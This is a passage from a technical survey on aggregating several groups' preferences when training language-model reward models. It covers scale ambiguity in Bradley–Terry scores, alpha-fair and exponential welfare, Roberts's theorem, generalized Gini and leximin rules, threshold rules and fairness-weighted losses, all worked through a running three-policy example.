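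### What comparisons leave open

The arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward model can differ between prompts as well as between groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that rewards under different prompts therefore need not share a common scale.

The problem need not affect ordinary training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to one prompt and standardizes their rewards against each other, which removes the constant. But a welfare function with α or κ above 0 depends on which group is worse off, and the constants affect which group that is.

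The unit of utility is also uncertain. Halpern and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model as a model of noisy perception, in which an annotator sees each response's utility plus a random error and picks the response that looks better. If the errors are twice as large, the fitted scores are half as far apart. Suppose two groups both value one response 1 unit more than another, but the second group's errors are twice as large. The first group picks the better response 73% of the time and the second only 62% of the time, so their reward models score the two responses 1 and 0.5 apart. From the comparisons alone, we can't tell whether the second group makes larger errors or cares less about the difference between the responses.

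Researchers usually deal with this by making assumptions. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user's choices are equally reliable. Even then, comparisons may not reveal which response has the highest average utility, because users within a group can differ. Let β be the reliability of users' choices (not the strength of the KL penalty). If each user makes one comparison, no algorithm can guarantee more than 92% of the average utility of the best single distribution over responses at β = 1, or more than 39% at β = 5, however many users take part.

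More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strongly someone prefers a response. But the worst case may be rare. In a test based on human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues found that the best fixed policy for the worst-served group was on average 1.08 times as good as the one their method learned.

### Three versions of the same scores

The running example shows how much the constants matter. The table gives the geometric mean of each policy's scores, which is the power mean at α = 1.

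| Scores | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.545 | 0.604 | 0.500 | B |
| 1 added to every score | 1.630 | 1.612 | 1.500 | A |
| 0.3 added to group 3's scores only | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.585 | A |

All three versions fit every group's comparisons equally well. Adding 1 to every score makes A the best policy because it shrinks the ratios between the groups' scores. Any common shift above 0.48 also makes A the best policy.

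In the last row, only group 3's scores change, and A wins because group 3 now looks better off. If group 3 really were better off by 0.3 under every policy, A would be the right choice at α = 1, but a developer cannot tell from the comparisons whether group 3 is better off by that amount.

The exponential family solves this problem only when every group's scores shift by the same amount. With κ = 2, the three policies score 0.549, 0.602 and 0.500, so B is best. Adding 1 to every score raises all three results by exactly 1, so B remains best. But adding 0.3 to group 3's scores alone gives 0.729, 0.716 and 0.581, so A is best again.

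Since exp(−κ(u + c)) = exp(−κc) · exp(−κu), adding c to one group's scores multiplies that group's term by exp(−κc). The shift of 0.3 therefore has the same effect as giving group 3 a weight of 0.55 while the other groups keep a weight of 1. At κ = 10, group 3's weight would be only 0.05. An arbitrary constant can thus do more damage when a developer chooses a larger κ to protect the worst-off group. Maximin is also vulnerable, since adding 0.3 to group 3's scores makes it pick B instead of C.

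### Which rules survive which changes

These shifts don't change how the average ranks policies, because adding a constant to one group's scores adds the same amount to every policy's total. The sum is the only symmetric rule with this property. To see why, compare two options that give groups 1 and 2 utilities of (0, t) and (t, 0) and give every other group the same utility. By symmetry, the options are equally good. Now add x to group 1's utilities and y − t to group 2's, so the options become (x, y) and (x + t, y − t). If shifts don't change the ranking, these options are also equally good. Moving utility from one group to another therefore never changes welfare, so welfare depends only on the total.

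The same argument works for units if all utilities are positive. By symmetry, (1, t) and (t, 1) are equally good. Multiplying group 1's utilities by x and group 2's by y/t gives (x, y) and (xt, y/t), which have the same product. If each group's unit is arbitrary, this rescaling can't change the ranking, so these two are also equally good. The ranking therefore depends only on the product, and the rule must be the Nash product.

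But the sum depends on the units. If group 3's scores double, the totals for A, B and C become 2.2, 2.3 and 2.0, and B replaces A as the best policy. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives a game theory example in which rescaling one player's payoffs changes the efficiency measure based on the sum but not the one based on the Nash product.

| Change to the scores | Sum | Nash product | Other alpha-fair rules | Exponential family | Minimum |
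|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant added for every group | same ranking | can change | can change | same ranking | same ranking |
| Different constant for each group | same ranking | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Same factor for every group | same ranking | same ranking | same ranking | can change unless κ is adjusted | same ranking |
| Different factor for each group | can change | same ranking | can change | can change | can change |

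No column in the table has "same ranking" in every row, but Bradley–Terry comparisons don't determine the constant added to each group's utilities. They also don't determine the factor multiplying those utilities unless every group's choices are equally noisy.

### Roberts's theorem

Economists worked out the general version of this problem in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule can combine people's rankings of options into one ranking. Amartya Sen proposed in 1970 that the rule use numerical utilities instead, and asked which comparisons between people those numbers support. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers answered part of that question in 1977, and Kevin Roberts extended their answer in 1980.

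The results share a few conditions. The rule must rank the options for every possible set of utilities, and the ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities under those two. An option that makes everyone better off must rank higher, and no single person may dictate the outcome. Transforming the utilities in a way that preserves all the meaningful information must not change the ranking. The table also assumes that the rule treats people symmetrically.

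| What the data allow | What remains arbitrary | Admissible rules |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons between people | each person's zero and unit | none |
| Comparing gains and losses | each person's zero, and a shared unit | the sum |
| Comparing levels | any increasing change applied to everyone | the utility at one fixed rank, such as the minimum |
| Comparing levels and gains | a shared zero and a shared unit | the sum, the minimum and some rules between them |
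| Comparing ratios | a shared unit | these and alpha-fairness, among others |

Roberts (2006) also explains these results in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. If only gains and losses can be compared between people, d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem allows weighted sums of utilities, and symmetry makes the weights equal. If only levels can be compared, welfare is the utility of the person at a certain rank, and a mild equity condition makes that rank the lowest.

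The fourth row matters most for choosing a value of inequality aversion. Suppose two people's utilities of 10 and 10 are as good as 8 and 14. Roberts shows that 9 and 12 must then be just as good, and so must 6 and 18, because changing the zero and unit of the utility scale turns one comparison into another. The rule accepts a loss of 1 to the worse-off person for a gain of 2 to the better-off person, however far apart they are. A weighted sum with 2/3 on the worse-off person and 1/3 on the better-off one has this property. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) lists only the sum, the minimum and the maximum for this case, which fits the power means it uses but leaves out such weighted sums.

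Under both alpha-fairness and the exponential family, the wider the gap between the worse-off and the better-off, the larger the gain to the better-off must be to justify a given loss to the worse-off. Both families therefore need more than comparable levels and gains. Alpha-fairness also needs a meaningful zero, and the exponential family needs a fixed unit. A developer who applies either family to ordinary reward scores assumes information that preference comparisons do not contain.

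One way around the theorem is to measure everyone's gains from a reference point, such as what each person would have without the system. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for road traffic, where the reference point is the cost at which a traveler would stay at home. Subtracting it removes the arbitrary zero point from each person's scale. The whole alpha-fair family is then admissible if everyone shares a unit, but only the Nash product remains if each person has their own. This does not contradict the first row of the table, because every comparison between two options now depends on the reference point, which the original conditions do not allow.

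The Nash product's indifference to units is also a weakness, even though it may make the rule seem the safest choice for reward models. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) notes that the rule ignores many fixed differences between people and allocates resources at random in many one-off problems. In the Pell Grant example, it would give the same answer whether the students who need the information stood to lose a little or to lose their chance of attending college.

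A common unit needs something outside the scores that every group values in a known way. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define one through a set of changes to the world, such as giving everyone t more units of some good. Utilities share a unit if each change raises everyone's utility by the same amount, t. Several units may fit the same preferences and can lead to different rankings, so someone still has to choose the unit. For instance, they show that the ordinary sum and the Nash product both add up comparable utilities but measure them in different units. Their construction also does not set a common zero, so we can use it to add utilities but not to tell who is worst off.

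### Repairs in use

Developers need some zero and unit before they can train, and each common way of setting them carries a value judgment.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) chooses a base policy and requires every objective to have the same average reward, C, under it. If the objectives are groups, this treats every group as equally well off under the base policy. If that policy already serves one group badly, the adjustment hides the disadvantage. Suppose the base policy is A and C is 0.67, A's average score. The adjusted scores are 0.67 for every group under A, but 0.47, 0.47 and 0.92 under B. Policy A now has the highest average and no inequality, so it wins at every value of α, including maximin. A large C also makes alpha-fairness behave more like the average.

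Another repair is to subtract each group's lowest score from all of its scores. Park and colleagues point out that Zhong and colleagues use a version of the Nash product that does this, so adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't affect it. This assumes that every group's worst outcome is equally bad, which is plausible if that outcome is extreme enough. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Kaneko and Nakamura, who gave the Nash welfare function an axiomatic basis in 1979, suggested using the death of everyone in society as the worst outcome. But a reward model's lowest score may just belong to the worst response in the sample.

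The result can then depend on options that nobody would choose. Across policies A, B and C, the lowest scores for groups 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. After subtraction, A and C each leave some group with zero, so B has the highest product. Suppose we add a policy D with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is no better than C for any group and worse for group 3. Group 3's lowest score falls to 0, the products for A and B become 0.032 and 0.018, and A now has the highest product.

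A developer can also replace scores with win rates, where a win rate is the probability that a group prefers the new policy's response to the reference policy's. Win rates depend only on differences between scores, so the constants cancel. The reference policy gets 0.5 from every group, which again treats all groups as equally well served at the start. Win rates also have a ceiling, so a group that always prefers the new response by a little scores the same as one that always prefers it by a lot.

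Differences in noise also distort win rates. If a new policy is better by 1 unit of utility for two groups, but one answers twice as noisily, the win rate is 73% for the less noisy group and 62% for the noisier one. Under maximin, the noisier group would count as worse off, although both gained equally. If the policy were worse by 1 unit for both, the win rates would be 27% and 38%, and the noisier group would look better off. Win rates are a reasonable substitute for gains in utility when all groups are equally noisy and rarely unanimous. Brodkey and colleagues derive bounds showing that, at β = 1, a win rate's distance from 50% is proportional to the utility difference to within about 8%.

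Bounded ratings, such as scores from 1 to 10, avoid the loss of information in comparisons and give every group the same highest and lowest possible score. But one group may use 2 for a mild annoyance and another for a serious harm. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume bounded utilities and state that the bounds do not make the utilities comparable. Some developers might also rescale each group's scores to run from 0 to 1. Adding these rescaled scores is known as relative utilitarianism, and it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. A group that barely cares which response it gets then counts as much as one whose access to college depends on the answer.

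A reference point with a clear meaning is easier to defend than one that comes from the data. Shilov and colleagues suggest the status quo, an outside option or a minimum level of service, depending on the application. For a chatbot, the outside option could be no answer. Adding a bad policy to the comparison would not move that reference point. The developer would still have to judge whether going without an answer is equally bad for every group, but people can discuss that question, unlike the offset of a neural network.

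Whichever repair they use, developers can check how large an error in the scale must be to change the result. In the running example at α = 1, adding more than 0.18 to group 3's scores makes A win instead of B. At α = 0, adding a constant to a group's scores does not change the winner, but multiplying group 3's scores by more than 1.6 makes B win instead of A.

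## Rank-based families: generalized Gini and leximin

If the data support comparisons of both levels and gains, Roberts's theorem allows weighted sums that give more weight to whoever is worse off. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied the general form of these rules. Sort the group utilities from worst to best, so that u₍₁₎ is the lowest and u₍K₎ the highest, and maximize

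W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + w_K u₍K₎,

where the rank weights w add up to 1 and never increase from one rank to the next. Equal weights give the average, and w₁ = 1 gives the minimum.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalized Gini welfare function to train agents that serve several users. They require positive weights that strictly decrease from the worst-off user to the best-off, because if two ranks had equal weights, a transfer between them would not change the welfare score.

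If the worst-off group in the running example has weight w₁ and the other two groups split the remaining 1 − w₁ equally, policy A (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.9 − 0.7w₁, policy B (0.7, 0.7, 0.45) scores 0.7 − 0.25w₁, and policy C scores 0.5. A is best when w₁ is below 4/9, B is best between 4/9 and 0.8, and C is best above 0.8.

These thresholds match the loss ratios of the two moves. At w₁ = 4/9, the worst-off group's weight is 1.6 times each other group's weight, and in the move from A to B the other groups lose 1.6 units for each unit the worst-off group gains. At w₁ = 0.8, the ratio is 8, which matches the move from B to C. Under alpha-fairness, the acceptable loss shrinks as the gap narrows, but with rank-based weights it stays the same until two groups change rank. A mixture of A and B therefore never scores higher than both, and the best policy changes abruptly at each threshold even if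 the model can mix policies.

### One parameter for all the weights

With K groups, a designer has K − 1 weights to choose. Donaldson and Weymark reduced them to one parameter in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality* (1980):

wᵢ = [(K − i + 1)^δ − (K − i)^δ] / K^δ for δ ≥ 1.

When δ is a whole number, welfare is the expected value of the lowest utility among δ groups drawn at random with replacement. The chance that every draw has rank i or better is ((K − i + 1)/K)^δ, so wᵢ is the chance that the lowest has rank exactly i.

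| δ | Weights, worst to best | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 0.511 | 0.561 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.704, 0.259, 0.037 | 0.407 | 0.524 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.802, 0.185, 0.012 | 0.338 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

Policy B is best for δ between 1.45 and 3.97.

The family is named after the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality that compares all pairs of incomes. At δ = 2, welfare is the average times one minus this coefficient. Bárcena-Martin and Silber describe the extension as raising the Gini's rank-based weights to higher powers.

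*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* objects to inequality measures of this kind because they can treat a transfer among millionaires like one that helps the very poor. This happens with three groups and δ = 2, where moving 0.1 from the best-off group to the middle one raises welfare as much as moving 0.1 from the middle group to the worst-off. At δ = 3, the second transfer raises welfare twice as much as the first. A designer who cares most about the worst-off group therefore has a reason to choose δ above 2.

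Another one-parameter version averages the utilities of the worst-off fraction q of groups and ignores the rest. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk. It equals the ordinary average at q = 1 and the minimum when q is at most 1/K. If the cutoff falls inside a group, that group gets partial weight. In the running example, A is best for q above 0.75, B for q between 0.42 and 0.75, and C for q below 0.42.

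The sum of the m lowest utilities also has a form that avoids sorting:

u₍₁₎ + … + u₍m₎ = max over c of [m · c − Σₖ max(0, c − uₖ)].

Raising c slightly adds m times the increase and subtracts the increase once for each group whose utility is below c, so the m-th lowest utility is a best choice of c. For policy A with m = 2, c = 0.9 gives 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is the sum of the two lowest utilities, 0.2 and 0.9.

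Every generalized Gini rule is a weighted average of these worst-group averages. So if one policy has a higher sum than another for the worst-off group, for the two worst-off groups, and so on up to all K groups, it scores higher under every choice of rank weights. A developer can check this before debating the weights.

### Rank instead of distance

Group 3 is 0.7 behind the others in policy A and 0.25 behind in policy B. A generalized Gini rule gives it the same weight under both policies because it ranks last in both. Under alpha-fairness with α = 2, its share of the weight is 91% in policy A and 55% in policy B.

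Because the weights depend only on rank, adding the same constant to all utilities or multiplying them all by the same positive factor leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Neither alpha-fairness nor the exponential family has both properties. This is an advantage with reward models, whose common zero and unit are arbitrary. However, adding a constant that differs between groups can still change the ranking. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, adding more than 0.425 to group 3's scores alone makes A the best policy instead of B.

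The drawback is that the weights jump when two groups swap ranks. Suppose the two worst-off groups have utilities of 0.50 and 0.51. With the same weights, the first group counts three times as much as the second, but a change of 0.02 in either utility can reverse that. Welfare changes only slightly, because the two utilities are almost equal when the groups swap, but the direction of a training step can change a great deal.

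Separability also fails. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model, X and Y, using the weights for δ = 2. Group 1 gets 0.4 from X and 0.5 from Y, and group 2 gets 0.8 from X and 0.6 from Y. Group 3 never uses the feature that differs, so it is equally satisfied with both.

| Group 3's utility under both versions | X | Y | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.589 | 0.578 | X |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.289 | Y |

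In moving from X to Y, group 2 loses two units for each unit that group 1 gains. When group 3 is well off, groups 1 and 2 hold the first two ranks and the acceptable loss is 5/3 units, so X scores higher. When group 3 is badly off, they hold the last two ranks and the acceptable loss is 3 units, so Y does. An error in group 3's reward model could therefore change the choice between X and Y, even though that choice doesn't affect group 3. A developer also can't evaluate a change by looking only at the groups it affects.

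The rule still satisfies a weaker form of separability. If every group has the same rank under all the policies being compared, the rule is an ordinary weighted sum, so an unconcerned group's utility cancels out.

### The worst case over permutations

Siddique and colleagues also give a form of the rule that needs no sorting. Take the K weights, assign them to the groups in every possible order, and keep the lowest weighted sum:

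W(u) = min over permutations s of Σₖ w_s(k) · uₖ.

To see why this gives the same result, suppose a better-off group j has the larger weight a and a worse-off group i has the smaller weight b. Swapping the two weights lowers the sum by (a − b)(uⱼ − uᵢ). The lowest sum therefore has the largest weight on the worst-off group, the second largest on the next, and so on. For policy A with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum is 0.76 if group 1 or 2 gets the 0.6, and 0.48 if group 3 gets it.

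This adversary resembles the one behind the exponential family, who could choose any weights but was penalized for moving away from equal ones. Here the adversary faces no penalty but can only choose which group gets which weight from a fixed list.

Each permutation of the weights gives a linear function of the utilities. The generalized Gini function is the minimum of these, so it is concave and piecewise linear. Because it is concave, a mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. A search over mixtures therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum, and standard linear programming can solve the problem when the options are few enough to list. With K groups there are K! permutations, about 3.6 million for ten groups, but sorting the utilities finds the one that gives the minimum without checking the rest. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair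 Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use these properties to learn a set of policies for users with different priorities.

### Leximin and Hammond's axiom

The utilities (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.9) have the same minimum, so a rule that considers only the minimum ranks them equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) calls this rule leximax and explains that any alternative to its solution that improves one group's utility must reduce the utility of a group that was already worse off.

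The economist Peter Hammond proposed the axiom behind leximin in 1976. Suppose group i is worse off than group j under both of two options, and every other group has the same utility under both. If i is better off under the second option and j is better off under the first, Hammond's equity axiom requires the second to be at least as good, regardless of the sizes of the gain and the loss. The Pigou–Dalton principle is much weaker, since it covers only transfers in which no utility is lost.

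Together with symmetry and strict monotonicity, Hammond's axiom leaves leximin as the only possible ranking. The running example shows how it forces the choice of C over B:

1. Start from B (0.7, 0.7, 0.45). Raise group 3 to 0.46 and lower group 1 to 0.48. By Hammond's axiom, the result (0.48, 0.7, 0.46) is at least as good.
2. Raise group 3 to 0.47 and lower group 2 to 0.48. The result (0.48, 0.48, 0.47) is again at least as good.
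3. C gives every group 0.5, which is better for all three, so C is better than B.

Anyone who prefers B must reject the axiom, perhaps because group 1 loses 0.22 in the first step so that group 3 can gain 0.01.

Leximin only needs to compare utility levels, so applying the same increasing function to every group's utility never changes its ranking. But it is discontinuous, which makes it sensitive to noise. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the solution can depend heavily on small variations in the utilities of worse-off groups, which may not be real if the utilities are noisy estimates.

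The discontinuity also prevents any welfare function from representing leximin over all possible utilities. Suppose a function W did so for two groups. For every number a between 0 and 0.5, W(a, 0.7) would have to be higher than W(a, 0.6), which leaves a gap between the two values. The gaps for different values of a cannot overlap, because the outcome with the higher minimum always ranks higher. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 0.5 than there are fractions.

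If utilities change only in fixed steps, a generalized Gini rule can represent leximin, but its weights become extreme. For scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, it is enough to make each weight 101 times the next. With ten groups, the largest weight is then about 10¹⁸ times the smallest, which exceeds the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* cites this kind of numerical instability as a reason not to compute leximin through weights.

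### Two different limits

Chen and Hooker describe alpha-fairness with infinite α as the maximin criterion. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), which studies how to spread information fairly through a social network, proves that the optimum is the leximin option once α passes some finite value. (Its α runs in the opposite direction, like the exponent p.) Both statements are correct because the first is about the power mean's value and the second is about which option ranks highest.

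Suppose option F has utilities (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) and option G has (0.5, 0.55, 0.95). Their minimums are equal, but F has the higher second-lowest utility, so leximin ranks F first. The power mean ranks G first at α = 1, but F overtakes G at about α = 8.8. At α = 20, the power mean is 0.528 for F and 0.526 for G. Both values approach 0.5 as α grows further, but F stays ahead at every larger finite α.

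If two options have the same lowest utilities, those terms cancel in the alpha-fair total, and the earlier threshold for comparing minimums applies to the groups that remain. Suppose the first utility that differs is a in one option and b in the other, with a greater than b, and that n groups remain, including this one. The first option must rank higher once

α > 1 + log n / log(a/b).

For F and G this gives 8.97. With a finite list of options, the largest of these thresholds is enough for the whole ranking. With infinitely many options, a and b can be arbitrarily close, so there may be no α that works for every pair. The same argument applies to the exponential family, with the difference a − b in place of the ratio.

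The limit of a generalized Gini rule depends on how the weights change as w₁ approaches 1. In Donaldson and Weymark's family, the ratio of each weight to the next grows without bound as δ increases, so the limit is leximin. If the other groups always share the remaining weight equally, the limit is maximin with ties broken by the average of those groups. This second rule would rank G above F.

### How to compute leximin

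The direct method solves a series of maximin problems. It first finds the highest possible minimum utility, z₁. It then requires every group to have at least z₁ and maximizes the second-lowest utility, continuing until all K ranks have a value. Sorting makes these constraints awkward, so *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work and constrains the sums of the lowest utilities instead. The formula that avoids sorting turns those sums into linear constraints.

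A common shortcut for computing leximin is to find the saturated groups, which cannot rise above the current minimum without pushing another group below it, then fix their utilities and raise the rest. Hartman and colleagues show that this can fail when the solver is slightly inaccurate. Suppose two groups share 1 unit and the solver returns a minimum of 0.49 instead of 0.5. Each group could still rise to 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so neither counts as saturated and the procedure may never end.

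An approximate leximin solution is also hard to define, because a small loss to the worst-off group can allow large gains for the others. If the exact solution is (1, 2, 3), accepting 0.9 for the worst-off group might make (0.9, 1000, 1000) possible. In that case (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) would be a poor approximation, even though it is only 10% lower for each group. Hartman and colleagues therefore reject a solution only if another is substantially better at some rank and no worse at any lower rank. With an allowed factor of one half and the options (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30), the last two are acceptable but the first is not, because the second has the same minimum and a second-lowest utility four times as high.

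If the solver for each step reaches at least a fraction ρ of the best possible value, the method guarantees an approximation factor of ρ²/(1 − ρ + ρ²) for any number of groups, which is 0.89 at ρ = 0.9. Henzinger and colleagues add that an approximation may be preferable to the exact solution because it can ignore tiny differences among the worst-off groups when they block large gains elsewhere.

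A later method avoids solving maximin problems. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities for any fixed, non-negative weights. With this solver, the method builds a lottery over options, and the lottery's expected utilities are leximin-optimal. If the solver reaches a fraction ρ of the best weighted sum, the lottery is leximin-optimal to within the same factor.

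Finding the best lottery is a linear program with one variable per option, and there may be too many options to list. The dual of this program, an equivalent problem in which variables and constraints swap roles, has one constraint per option. Each constraint caps that option's weighted sum of utilities. The solver finds the option with the highest weighted sum, so checking that option is enough to test every constraint. If that option breaks its constraint, the method changes the weights and calls the solver again.

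When indivisible goods are divided among people with additive utilities, giving each item to whoever values it most maximizes total utility, but finding the allocation with the highest minimum utility is NP-hard. The reduction still finds a leximin-optimal lottery over allocations in polynomial time.

For a language model, each call would require a training run with fixed group weights, and the result would be a lottery over the trained models. The method requires non-negative utilities, so one would first have to choose a zero point for the raw reward scores. A lottery is also fair only in expectation. Henzinger and colleagues warn that an expected utility of 0.5 for every group can mean an even chance of full utility or none.

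### Threshold rules

Another way to combine the average and the minimum is to switch between them. Williams and Cookson proposed two such rules for two people in 2000, which *Operational Research* (2023) distinguishes by their thresholds. With an efficiency threshold, the rule follows maximin until others lose too much, and then switches some people to the utilitarian criterion. With an equity threshold, the rule is utilitarian until inequality becomes too great.

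Hooker and Williams extended the efficiency version to any number of people in 2012. For K groups, their rule simplifies to

W(u) = u_min + Σ over the other groups of max(uₖ, u_min + Δ).

Every group within Δ of the worst-off group counts as if its utility were exactly Δ above the minimum. A gain to the worst-off group raises all of these values, so that group's weight equals the number of groups within Δ of the minimum, including itself. Chen and Hooker consider Δ easier to interpret than α because it is measured in units of utility and defines who counts as disadvantaged.

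In the running example, the compromise, B, is never best under this rule. A is best when Δ is below 0.25, and C is best when Δ is above it. At Δ = 0.25, A and C both score 2.0, while B scores 1.85.

The equity version replaces the maximum in the formula with a minimum, so that no group counts as more than Δ above the worst-off. Setting Δ = 0 gives maximin, and a large Δ gives the sum. C is best for Δ below 0.075, B from there to 0.625, and A above that. Because this version is concave, Elçi and colleagues could extend it to many people with a linear program in 2022, while the efficiency version needs integer variables. The equity version's drawback is that further gains to a group already more than Δ above the worst-off don't increase measured welfare.

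The efficiency version has a different weakness. With Δ = 0.3 and utilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the middle group could fall to 0.2 without changing welfare. Moving 0.1 from the best-off group to the middle one would lower welfare from 1.6 to 1.5, so the rule violates the Pigou–Dalton principle.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* fixes the first fault by combining the sum with leximin instead of maximin. It maximizes a sequence of functions, starting with the Hooker–Williams rule, which sets the lowest utility. The second function holds that value fixed and gives extra weight to the next-lowest group, and so on until the next group is more than Δ above the minimum. The remaining groups then count equally. On problems in healthcare and emergency shelter planning, the method took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ. But because the sequence still begins with the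 Hooker–Williams rule, it also switches directly from A to C in the running example.

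## How the parameter enters reward-model training

Developers can apply inequality aversion at three points before they train a policy. They can apply it to a reward model's prediction errors, so that training concentrates on the groups whose choices the model predicts worst. They can apply it to the learned rewards, by using a welfare function to combine the groups' scores, and to data collection, by spending more of the annotation budget on people whose preferences the training data represent poorly.

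Separate reward models can predict every group's choices equally well, even perfectly, and a developer can still train a policy that serves one group badly. Prediction error measures how accurately a reward model predicts a group's choices, while the reward estimates how much the group likes a response. In the running example, policy A gives group 3 a utility of 0.2 and the other groups 0.9, however accurate the reward models are.

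### Unequal prediction errors

Let Lₖ be group k's loss, the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over its comparisons. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all comparisons, so the groups with the most data dominate. Cousins's malfare replaces this average with a power mean of the group losses:

(Σₖ ηₖLₖ^p)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1,

where the weights ηₖ add up to 1. Inequality aversion rises with p here, and group k's implied weight is proportional to ηₖLₖ^(p−1).

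Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) use exponentials instead in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*. Applied to groups, their objective is

(1/t) log Σₖ ηₖ exp(tLₖ).

Minimizing this for a positive t is the same as maximizing exponential welfare with κ = t and each group's utility set to −Lₖ. A negative t reduces the weight of large losses, which helps when some labels are wrong. Either sign can be appropriate for preference data, since a large loss may come from a neglected group or a careless annotator.

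Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer the first of two responses and 20% always prefer the second. A single reward model fitted with p = 1 and weights equal to these shares predicts that the first response wins 80% of the time. Raising p increases the aversion to unequal losses. The prediction falls to 64% at p = 2 and 55% at p = 5, and approaches 50% as p grows. The minority gains some protection, but only because the model's scores for the two responses move closer together.

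Losses are easier to combine than utilities. A loss of zero means the same thing for every group, that the model predicted each choice with certainty. Also, when p ≥ 1, raising every loss by ε raises malfare, their power mean, by at most ε. So if sampling error leaves every group's estimated loss within ε of its true value, the estimated malfare is within ε too.

Power means of utilities can magnify errors near zero. If two groups have utilities of 0 and 1, the geometric mean is 0. If the developer estimates the first utility at 0.01, the geometric mean becomes 0.1, so the error grows tenfold. For α above 1 and K groups, errors can grow by a factor of up to K^(1/(α−1)), which is 3 for three groups at α = 2. Power means of losses behave better in this respect, and Cousins uses this to define fair-PAC learning, which requires an algorithm to come close to the lowest possible malfare with a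 limited amount of data, for every p ≥ 1.

Malfare and tilting can both give extra weight to a group for which training cannot improve the model's predictions any further. If a group's members split evenly on every pair, no model can reduce that group's loss below 0.69. A group whose members agree 95% of the time has a minimum loss of 0.20. When both losses are at their minimum and the groups have equal shares, the divided group gets 3.5 times the other group's weight under malfare with p = 2, and about 12 times under tilting with t = 5. A developer can avoid this by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that a separate model reaches on that group's data.

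### Finding a compromise

A single shared reward model can fail to detect some compromises even when p is well chosen. Zhong and colleagues describe a population whose two halves have opposite preferences over three alternatives.

| Alternative | First half | Second half | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

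Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first half prefers A to B 62% of the time and the second half 38%. The pooled rate is 50% for this pair and every other, so a reward model fitted to the pooled data gives all three alternatives the same score. Minimizing malfare gives the same result at every p, because the two halves' choices are mirror images and equal scores give both halves the same loss.

If the group labels are kept, the two columns of rewards can be learned separately. All three averages are equal, so α = 0 still does not single out B, but any α above 0 does. This result depends on the zero points of the rewards, which comparisons do not determine. For example, adding more than 0.5 to all of the second half's rewards makes A win under the Nash product.

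B's advantage also depends on what the welfare function is applied to. Zhong and colleagues average each group's reward over the policy's responses and then combine the averages. A policy that gives answers A and C half the time each would therefore tie with B, because each half of the population gets 0.5 on average. They exclude such policies from their analysis of reward-based welfare by considering only deterministic ones.

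Park and colleagues combine the groups' rewards for each response before averaging over responses. With κ = 2, A and C each score 0.28 and B scores 0.50, so B beats the coin flip. Combining the rewards first produces a single reward function that developers can use in ordinary RLHF. It also penalizes a model that favors one group on some prompts and another group on others, even if both groups do equally well overall. Developers have to decide whether they want fairness in each response or fairness across all use.

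### Does the welfare function change how much data is needed?

Zhong and colleagues analyze a pipeline that turns the groups' comparisons into one policy. The pipeline represents each prompt and response by a fixed list of d numerical features, such as the output of a pretrained model's last hidden layer. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Zhong and colleagues assume that the groups' weight vectors are all combinations of s shared directions, where s is much smaller than d. For instance, two groups may both care about brevity and accuracy and differ only in how much weight they give each.

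The pipeline has three steps:

1. Fit the shared directions and each group's coefficients together, using every group's comparisons but keeping the labels.
2. Build a confidence set for each group, containing the reward functions that remain plausible given its data.
3. Score every policy by its welfare under the least favorable rewards in these sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

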